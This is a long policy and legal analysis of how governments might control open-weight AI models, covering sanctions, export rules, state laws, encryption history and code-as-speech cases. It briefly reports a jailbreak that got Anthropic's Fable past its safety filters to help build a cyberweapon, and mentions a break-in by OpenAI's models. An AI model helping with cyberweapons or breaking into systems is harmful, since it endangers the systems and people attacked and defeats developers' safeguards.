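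Zhipu kept releasing open models after BIS listed it and several subsidiaries in January 2025. BIS said that Zhipu's AI research advanced China's military modernisation, and Zhipu said that the decision had no factual basis. The company sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. By July, according to Shen, GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese language model to rank in the global top three on leading benchmarks. Cerebras, an American chipmaker, sold access to earlier GLM models from its own servers, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models.

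It is hard to tell how much the listing hurt Zhipu. Exporting the most powerful American chips to any Chinese company already required a licence, so the listing changed less than it would have a few years earlier. Zhipu might have built better models without it.

Distrust of Chinese companies may have encouraged them to release models openly. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in 2025 that Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning they would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers. But they would run a Chinese model on their own servers.

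### Kimi K3 and the American threats

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights later that month. Before the release, US official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned chips and copying Claude's abilities, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Uren reports. Moonshot still uploaded the full weights on July 27. China's government, the only one that could easily have stopped the upload, let it go ahead.

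Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House's account (Stan). Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI before joining OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not fully explain K3's performance. He was also surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model, according to Cheung and Wang.

By mid-October the U.S. government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Earlier, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Listing the companies would not have stopped Americans from downloading their weights.

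Congress has focused instead on American users. A House bill introduced on October 1 would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", and from buying software that relies on such models. A software company that builds on K3 could therefore lose its government customers. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Zhou notes that the Senate version also covers "derivative models", which are made by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging a restricted model.

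The government can enforce these rules fairly well because it is the customer and can refuse to pay. Tracing a derivative is harder, because a small company may download a fine-tuned model under an unfamiliar name without knowing that it descends from Qwen.

### Could sanctions cover the weights?

Sanctions go further than the Entity List. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the Treasury can block property in which a sanctioned foreign person or company has an interest, and Americans are then barred from almost all dealings with them. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, American customers could not pay for its services and American cloud companies could not host them. It is less clear whether an American could still download K3 from someone else's page.

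The closest precedent is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, which concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. People put cryptocurrency into a shared pool and withdraw it later, which hides the link between sender and recipient. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. By then its developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove the main programs. Six users sued the Treasury over the sanctions.

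In November 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the Tornado Cash users. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from these programs, so the North Korean hackers could keep using them whatever the Treasury did. The court therefore held that the programs were not property and the Treasury could not block them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

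Published weights share the feature that decided the case, since Moonshot cannot stop anyone who already has a copy of K3 from running it. But Moonshot attaches a licence to the model and may own copyright in it, which would give it some legal right to exclude people. The Treasury could call that right an interest in property. This argument depends on whether copyright protects weights, which is unsettled because software, not a human author, sets the numbers. The Treasury could more easily target Moonshot's own Hugging Face page than a copy on a stranger's page, since Moonshot controls the account and Hugging Face provides Moonshot with a service.

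The ruling also binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so judges elsewhere could disagree. Another obstacle, which applies nationwide, is that Congress has exempted imports of "information or informational materials" from the 1977 act. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A model that people download for free seems to fit the exemption at least as well as a video app does.

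None of this protects the people behind the software. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Storm lived in the United States, where prosecutors could arrest him.

### California and New York

American states can regulate companies that sell to their residents. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and does not require the developer to be incorporated or headquartered in the state. California courts presume that the state's laws do not reach conduct wholly outside it, so a case against a foreign developer would probably rest on the model's availability to Californians. The statute's definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, which covers releasing open weights.

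Before deploying a new model, a developer must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before count as "large" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

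Moonshot could publish one of the world's most capable open-weight models and still face no fine under SB 53, because its annual recurring revenue, which TechRepublic puts at $300 million after K3, is below the law's threshold. Alibaba and ByteDance are far above the threshold, and Alibaba also has a New York listing and a US cloud business to protect.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will take effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company could not have avoided it just by moving its offices out of state.

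Both laws work better on companies that run their own models, because a developer like Moonshot cannot report incidents it never hears about. SB 53 can still make a large developer explain its safety precautions before release but does not let California forbid the release.

A developer could argue that California lacks the authority to regulate companies in other states or countries. The US Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected.

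The federal government is a bigger threat to these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order cannot override a state law on its own. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. A federal law replacing the state ones would give developers a single set of duties, but would make a company with no American business only slightly easier to reach.

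### Moving the company

Companies sometimes respond to strict rules by moving to a country with looser ones, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin argued in 1997 that the internet would make this much easier, because people could do business under foreign rules without leaving home. Open weights seem to fit this argument, because a developer in a permissive country can upload one file and reach users everywhere without opening an office abroad.

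A country can try to stop a developer from leaving its jurisdiction. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion deal, and The Straits Times reports that the authorities have investigated Manus and other AI startups that moved abroad for possible breaches of export control law. Meta runs none of its social networks in mainland China, but it had reason to take the order seriously because it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

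China's export rules apply when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, so relocating a company can itself be an export. China could therefore make this claim without treating Manus as a Chinese company. The October registration rule also covers the sale of a Chinese technology owner to a foreign buyer. The authorities have much less basis to act against founders who leave before they have built anything, although China still has power over citizens who visit or have family there.

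Moving may help more against a foreign government's rules. Under the American chip restrictions, a startup that really moves from Beijing to Singapore, and has no Chinese parent, may be able to buy chips that it could not have bought before. It would have to persuade suppliers and officials that the move was real, which is difficult if most of its engineers are still in Beijing.

Moving out of California would do little to help a developer avoid SB 53, which applies regardless of where the developer is based. When opponents of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, warned in 2024 that it would drive AI companies out, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state. To escape such a rule, a company has to give up its Californian customers. A company that relies on subscriptions will seldom do so, but a developer that gives its weights away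 and earns its money in another country can do so and lose almost no revenue, and Californians will still be able to download the model.

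## When posting a file online counts as an export

When someone in Berlin downloads a model from a server in Virginia, American law could treat the download as an export and require the developer to get a licence before posting the weights. It generally does not, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude files that anyone can get. In the 1990s the US government made an exception to that exclusion for encryption software and tried to keep strong encryption inside the country. That attempt is the closest precedent for a control on open weights.

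### Exports with and without a border

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that exporters do not need a licence for everything the EAR cover. Items that the EAR cover but BIS's control list does not mention are classed as EAR99, and companies can send them to most countries without a licence.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export, so emailing a file to Berlin is an export, as is mailing a disk there.

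If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law also treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Source code is a program as programmers write it. The rule doesn't cover object code, the translated version that a computer runs.

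Suppose a Chinese engineer on a work visa opens a secret weights file at a company's San Francisco office. If the weights are technology, the company has exported them to China, and it needs a licence if BIS controls exports of those weights to China. If a colleague with a green card opened the same file, there would be no export, because permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR.

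### Why published files fall outside

Technology and software are "published", and so outside the EAR, once they have been made "available to the public without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". The examples in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* include library collections, open conferences and posting on public websites. Weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face fit this description easily.

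A file is not yet public when the developer starts to upload it, which raises the question of whether the upload needs a licence. An older official set of questions and answers, preserved as Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, addressed the same question for a scientist sending a paper to a foreign journal. The scientist needed no licence, because the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". By that reasoning, a developer needs no licence for the upload that makes its weights public.

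A developer could lose this protection by restricting what people do with their copies. If users must promise not to pass the weights on, the weights are arguably not published. A ban on military use, like the one in Meta's licence, is less of a problem because it limits use, not distribution. Charging money is compatible with publication, at least for encryption source code, which BIS treats as public even if companies must pay a royalty to sell products built on it.

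The exemption has two exceptions, one for certain encryption software and one for files that a machine can use to make a gun.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and an eavesdropper who knows the method can try every possible key until one works. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so no computer could try every 128-bit key.

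Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could usually export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were limited to 40 bits, so Netscape gave Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted with the foreign version, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

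In June 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program he had written that let anyone encrypt email strongly. Somebody posted it on internet discussion boards, and people abroad soon had copies. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in February 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then PGP was probably the most widely used email encryption program in the world, and the investigation had not removed any copies from circulation.

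The government did not restrict the export of printed books. Zimmermann published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 his company printed the code for PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes with more than 6,000 pages. Supporters bought the books in the United States and took them to Europe. Volunteers led by Ståle Schumacher in Norway scanned the pages, converted the images to text and corrected the errors by hand. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work, and anyone outside the United States could then legally download the result.

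The EAR still makes this distinction between paper and disk. A printed book of encryption source code is not itself subject to BIS's rules, but the same code on a CD can be.

### Moving the programmers

Other projects avoided the controls by doing the work outside the United States. Theo de Raadt ran OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, from Calgary. Canada largely exempted freely available software from its export controls, so the project could build strong encryption into the system and ship it worldwide, as long as the encryption code came from people outside the United States. In June 1999 ten developers met in Calgary to write encryption code, partly to avoid American export law.

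Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system, had contributors and download servers in many countries. It kept its encryption programs in a separate archive, called "non-US", on servers outside the United States. Americans could legally import the programs from that archive, but a server in the United States could not legally send them abroad. Users had to add the second archive to their settings to get a secure system.

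Foreign users still got strong encryption, even though both projects obeyed the law and no American exported anything. The law mainly affected where programmers did the work.

### The rules since 2000

The Commerce Department took over control of most encryption at the end of 1996 and gave up most of that control in January 2000. Programmers could then post public source code after emailing the government its web address. Under the January 2000 rule, posting source code on a public website did not count as "knowledge" of a prohibited export, even though people in embargoed countries could reach the site (copy archived by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group). Posters also did not have to investigate who was downloading the code. In October the department also let people post the object code, or ready-to-run version, of free programs without screening downloads (Federal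 Register, 2000).

Debian's lawyers took time to confirm that the change was safe, and the project first put encryption in its main archive with its July 2002 release.

Some special rules remain. For encryption software that BIS still controls, making the file available online to people abroad is an export in its own right, "unless the person making the 'software' available takes precautions". BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* sets out what the precautions must include for some of the more sensitive products:

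- The site checks the address of every computer outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and refuses those that belong to a foreign government, such as addresses ending in ".gov" or ".mil".
- It warns every downloader that the software is subject to export controls.
- Every downloader has to confirm that the software is not for a government and that they understand the controls.

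These checks are easy to pass. A foreign intelligence officer can download the file from a home connection and tick the box.

Open-source developers can now mostly ignore US export rules on encryption. Under *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, public source code is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since March 2021, programmers have had to email the government only if their code uses "non-standard cryptography", roughly secret or home-made methods. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, advises developers to work out whether their code is subject to the EAR before they think about licences.

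BIS explains in the same section that it controls encryption software because of what the software can do, not because of any ideas it might convey. That reasoning could also apply to weights, since almost everyone who downloads a model wants to use it rather than read the numbers. Several courts in the 1990s had to decide whether source code was also speech.

### What the encryption controls achieved

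U.S. export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in mass-market products. Most people use whatever encryption their software comes with, so for several years a typical Netscape user abroad had a 40-bit browser even though stronger encryption programs were free. How much the intelligence agencies gained from this is probably still secret.

The controls did little to keep strong encryption from people who specifically wanted it, who would have included the more careful spies and criminals. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which offered strong encryption.

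American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. In 1996 a National Research Council committee estimated the losses at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year and recommended gradually relaxing the controls, but not abolishing them.

The weak versions also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites, including some belonging to the US government, still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using them. Breaking one such key cost about $100 in rented computing time.

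Weights are harder to recreate than encryption code. A good programmer abroad could write an encryption program from a published description of the method, but a paper about a model isn't enough to rebuild its weights. That would require training the model again, with chips the United States may control. Printing the weights would be impractical, because a model with 70 billion parameters would fill more than 90 million pages, at four characters per parameter and 3,000 characters per page.

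Once weights are online, they spread as easily as the encryption program PGP did. Chinese developers already publish strong models, much as foreign programmers were already writing strong encryption. Export controls on American releases could delay access to the best American open models, but would probably send many users to Chinese ones.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

The January 2025 framework put AI weights on BIS's control list for the first time, under the code 4E091 ("4" for computers, "E" for technology). The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. That much computing would take about 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for a year at about 40 percent of their top speed.

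According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS exempted open-weight models of any size, as well as closed models that exceeded the threshold but were less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model. The second exemption made the control depend on which models were freely available, since there is little point in restricting a closed model when anyone can download a better one. It also meant that if a Chinese company published a stronger open-weight model, an American rival's closed weights would no longer be controlled.

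BIS said that exempting open weights was "consistent with its general practice". It also cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, which recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being. BIS also wanted to limit the rule to the "starkest risks" and leave most AI technology alone.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was mainly worried about theft. Someone who steals a set of weights can immediately copy them and send them anywhere, so BIS wanted the most advanced weights stored abroad only under strict security. It regulated where the weights were stored and expressly put no new restrictions on foreigners using a model through an app or a programming interface (API).

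*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open-source AI development outside the control. The objection would be fair if the control were meant to keep capabilities from China, because a Chinese laboratory could download an exempt model. But that was never its purpose, since restricting access to a file makes sense only while the file is secret.

BIS stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025, but the entry stayed in the regulations, unused, until its removal in November 2026. Meanwhile, lawyers disagreed over whether to call it rescinded. Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR, but mostly as unlisted items that companies can send to most countries.

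### The order against Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that went much further than 4E091. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day.

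The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for something that would not otherwise require one. BIS had regularly used such letters to stop chip exports to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

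The government acted after learning of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safety filters. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that Fable could help build a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

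Anthropic said it had seen a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known flaws in software. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company argued that if this were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in a statute.

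### Whether a prompt is an export

A Fable user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back. To justify the order, the government had to show that this exchange exports something.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers what the controlled item might be. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, possibly including people who could fix the jailbreak. The controlled item could also be the models' answers. If the EAR control a hacking tool, an answer that explains how to build it may itself be controlled technology. But that theory would cover only some answers, while the letter covered all access to the models.

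This left access itself as the export, a theory lawyers found hard to reconcile with BIS's record. Rozenshtein notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites the 2009 and 2014 opinions that had let Chinese developers rent chips remotely, and a third from 2011.

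Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's strongest possible reply, that access might amount to handing over the technology because foreign companies can distil a model through its answers. The essay responds that BIS does not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable a release of the weights.

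The analogy is good but not perfect. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have systematically distilled Claude, and answers from a strong model may be more useful to them than reverse-engineered code usually is.

The essay also suggests that the exemption for published software might have helped Anthropic. This argument seems weak because Anthropic had given subscribers access to Fable without publishing the model itself, so they could not copy it or give it to anyone else.

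The letter's other problem was its reach. One of its two legal grounds was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order also covered civilians in countries such as Norway. The other ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the government had a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide ban.

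### Withdrawal and lawsuit

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the models' outputs were information the government is not allowed to block.

Lutnick eased the order on June 26. Selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign staff, could use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic's foreign employees regained access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the second letter expressly mentioned deemed exports, so the department had not given up its theory.

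It lifted the rest of the order on June 30. The letter, quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026), said that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, and DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security problems proactively. Because the order ended a week after Legion sued, the court probably had little left to decide, and whether access counts as an export remained open.

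Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the reversal showed how hard it was to maintain the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may have influenced officials, but Lutnick gave Anthropic's concessions as the reason, and the order had at least stopped everyone from using the models.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the department had not needed to consult other agencies before sending the letter. Members of both parties questioned the agency's approach, and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler told another member that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI, Google and other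 American companies that run their own models have reason to take him seriously. On the day Lutnick eased the order, another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to.

### The same letter, one day after an upload

If Anthropic had instead posted Fable's weights on Hugging Face on June 11, the letter would have arrived the next afternoon, after thousands of people had downloaded the file.

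Anthropic could have shut down its own service, but not those copies. It could switch off the real Fable only because every prompt passed through computers it controlled. It did not need to know where its users were to do this, and because it did not know, it shut out Americans along with everyone else.

A restriction would have failed legally as well as technically, because BIS can use an "is informed" letter only for items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. Lutnick therefore could not have imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's page, Hugging Face or a student in Norway who shared a copy.

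BIS would have had a stronger position if it had known about the plan on June 10. Secret weights on a server in the United States are subject to the EAR, so BIS could have required a licence to send them abroad. Anthropic could still have argued that publishing them needed no licence, because the upload itself would have taken them outside the EAR. To rule out that argument, BIS would have to exclude weights from the definition of "published", as it has done for encryption.

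Such an exception would also affect foreign models. The EAR cover everything in the United States, so a copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on an American server is exempt only because it is published. If powerful weights remained subject to the EAR after publication, American hosts might need a licence to serve K3 to anyone abroad. Another Just Security article warns that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. Hosts could instead use the lighter address checks that still apply to some encryption software, but these would stop almost nobody trying to get a model.

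### Khawam on chokepoints

Joe Khawam, who worked on export controls as a State Department lawyer for more than a decade, accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning places that many people have to pass through and that a government can watch.

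The encryption export controls worked for a while because Netscape and Microsoft, which supplied most of the world's browsers, had to obey American law. The controls failed when software could spread without such a company, as with a free program posted on a discussion board.

The clearest chokepoint for AI is the supply of advanced chips. Secret weights are another, because a company usually keeps them in a few places and BIS can require a licence before they leave the country or a foreign engineer sees them. A hosted service can also be a chokepoint, as Fable's users discovered, though the legal basis for using it as one is doubtful.

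The government loses control of each of these models once a laptop in another country holds a working copy, which happens quickly for small models. The largest models, such as K3, still need a lot of hardware to run, so most people use them through cloud companies, many of which buy their chips from Nvidia. BIS could try to extend its November 2026 rule on remote computing, which is aimed at Chinese companies, to data centres that run particular models for other dangerous customers, but it would have to know what the customers were running.

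## Whether governments may forbid publication

BIS could take powerful weights out of the "published" exclusion by rewriting a regulation, and Congress could require a licence before anyone posts them. Either step would restrict what people in the United States can put online, so a developer or host could sue under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The amendment also limits state governments, and it matters well beyond America because Hugging Face and several leading developers are American. No court has yet decided whether it covers model weights, so a judge would have to start from older cases about encryption programs, a program for copying DVDs and files for printing guns.

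### The argument that code is speech

In the 1990s, programmers who wanted to publish encryption software argued as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects the exchange of ideas in any notation, including notations most people can't read, such as equations or sheet music.
2. Programmers use source code to explain methods to each other, often more precisely than they could in English.
3. Code doesn't lose this protection because a computer can also run it, just as a recipe is still speech when a cook follows it.
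4. A licence requirement is a prior restraint, meaning that officials can silence someone before publication. American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech.

Judges have mostly accepted the second premise for source code, but they disagree about the third. Even if the government loses on the first three, it can still win if it has a strong enough reason and a fair procedure.

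Philip Karn, an American engineer, tested the argument first. In 1994 the State Department told him he could freely export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption source code printed in it, but not a diskette holding the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial judge in Washington ruled for the government, in a decision that does not bind other courts. He assumed the code was speech, but found that officials were restricting the diskette because foreigners could encrypt messages with it, not because of any idea it expressed. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the controls, an appeals court sent the case back without ruling on the speech question.

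The mathematician Daniel Bernstein got further. In 1999 two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that encryption source code was expressive because cryptographers published it to state their hypotheses precisely and let colleagues test them. The judges struck down the licence requirement because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no effective court oversight. They took no position on object code. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not a precedent, although the Third Circuit found it "illuminating" in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

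Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score that only musicians can read. It chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules met that standard. *Junger* still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

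The fourth case concerned copyright rather than exports. Eric Corley's hacker magazine posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, and film studios sued under a 1998 copyright law that bans distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when they convey information to a programmer. It still upheld the ban, even though hundreds of other sites already had copies, because the law targeted what the program did when someone ran it. *Corley* binds federal courts in New York, where Hugging Face has its headquarters, as well as in Connecticut and Vermont.

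Of these four men, only Bernstein won an appellate ruling against a restriction, and the court withdrew that ruling. *Junger* and *Corley* are good authority that code can be speech, but *Corley* also supports banning code that does something harmful.

### The Liberator

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, the founder of a Texas company called Defense Distributed, posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Within days the State Department ordered him to take the files down while it decided whether they were munitions that needed an export licence. He complied, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. The department took about two years to decide that he needed a licence.

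Defense Distributed sued in 2015 over export controls on its files for 3D-printing guns. A trial judge in Texas refused to suspend the controls during the case, and the Fifth Circuit agreed in 2016, citing the risk of permanent harm to national security if the files went abroad. The appeals court did not decide whether the files were speech.

The Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed in June 2018, agreeing to let the company post its files and to take them off the munitions list. The company put them back online in late July. Several states sued in Seattle, and within days a federal judge blocked the settlement. The company then mailed the files to customers on USB drives for some months.

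In January 2020 the government tried again, with new rules that moved most non-military guns from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce doesn't normally control files on public websites because they count as "published", so the move would have unintentionally lifted export controls on the gun files. Commerce therefore added an exception, 15 CFR 734.7(c). According to the eCFR, a file stays under export control even when posted if it is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool and would produce a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver.

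In *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had singled out the internet because online copies of the files spread easily and untraceably and could arm people who would attack Americans or their allies. It left books and library collections alone and said that people could still freely discuss the ideas behind the files.

Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued over the new rules, and the Seattle judge again stopped the transfer of the gun files. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit overruled him two to one because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the change, as AmmoLand's *Ninth Circuit Panel Finds in Favor of SAF, First Amendment, State Department* (2021) reports. Reason noted that the ruling did not rest on the First Amendment. A new licence requirement took effect with the Commerce exception on May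 26, 2021, so not everyone was free to post the files, despite headlines such as BloombergQuint's *Ghost Gun Plans Can Be Posted Online After Court Ruling*.

BIS interprets the exception broadly. According to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), the type of file doesn't matter if software can convert it into code for making the gun, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply. Files posted before May 26 also needed a licence to stay online.

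### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, and in November the state made it a crime to give printable gun code to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law applies to Defense Distributed, a Texas publisher, when its readers are in New Jersey. The company resumed online distribution in 2020 but now screens visitors and refuses unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States.

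It also sued in Texas over the state's actions. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction over New Jersey's attorney general, but the Fifth Circuit reversed because the attorney general had aimed his enforcement at a Texas company. The Texas court later transferred the claims to New Jersey. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that the transfer was wrong and had the Texas court ask for the claims back, but the New Jersey court refused to return them.

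On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against Defense Distributed. It rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score because a score has no purely functional use, whereas some code only makes a machine do something. A publisher must first show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Courts are to consider whether the file is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

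The judges did not decide whether the gun files meet this test. The company's complaint said little about what each file contained or how people used it, and the company had turned down a chance to add detail. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) points out that the ruling still helps technology companies because it confirms that code can qualify for protection.

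The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that judges should wait to consider what code does until they decide whether the government's reasons are good enough. It says that a Florida court adopted the Third Circuit's test two weeks after the ruling. It also relies on a 2022 opinion from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that described writing code as protected speech, though the government had conceded that point. New Jersey first declined to answer the petition, but the justices asked for a response, and the state filed one on November 25, according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will take the case.

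### A gun-file rule for weights

BIS could follow the 2020 rule and keep weights above some threshold under export control even after someone posts them. It could also apply the rule to weights already online, as it did with gun files, which would require Hugging Face to remove old models or obtain a licence to keep serving them abroad. Because the EAR cover American goods anywhere, a copy on a Norwegian student's laptop might come under American law too, though American officials could do little to enforce it.

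A rule on publishing model weights would be harder to write than one on publishing gun files. The Liberator file is for making one object, a pistol, so an official can tell whether a rule covers it. A language model can write a wedding speech or code for a cyberattack, and a rule based on the number of operations used in training would cover a large model whatever people used it for. A rule based on dangerous abilities would be closer to the government's concern, but someone would have to test each model first.

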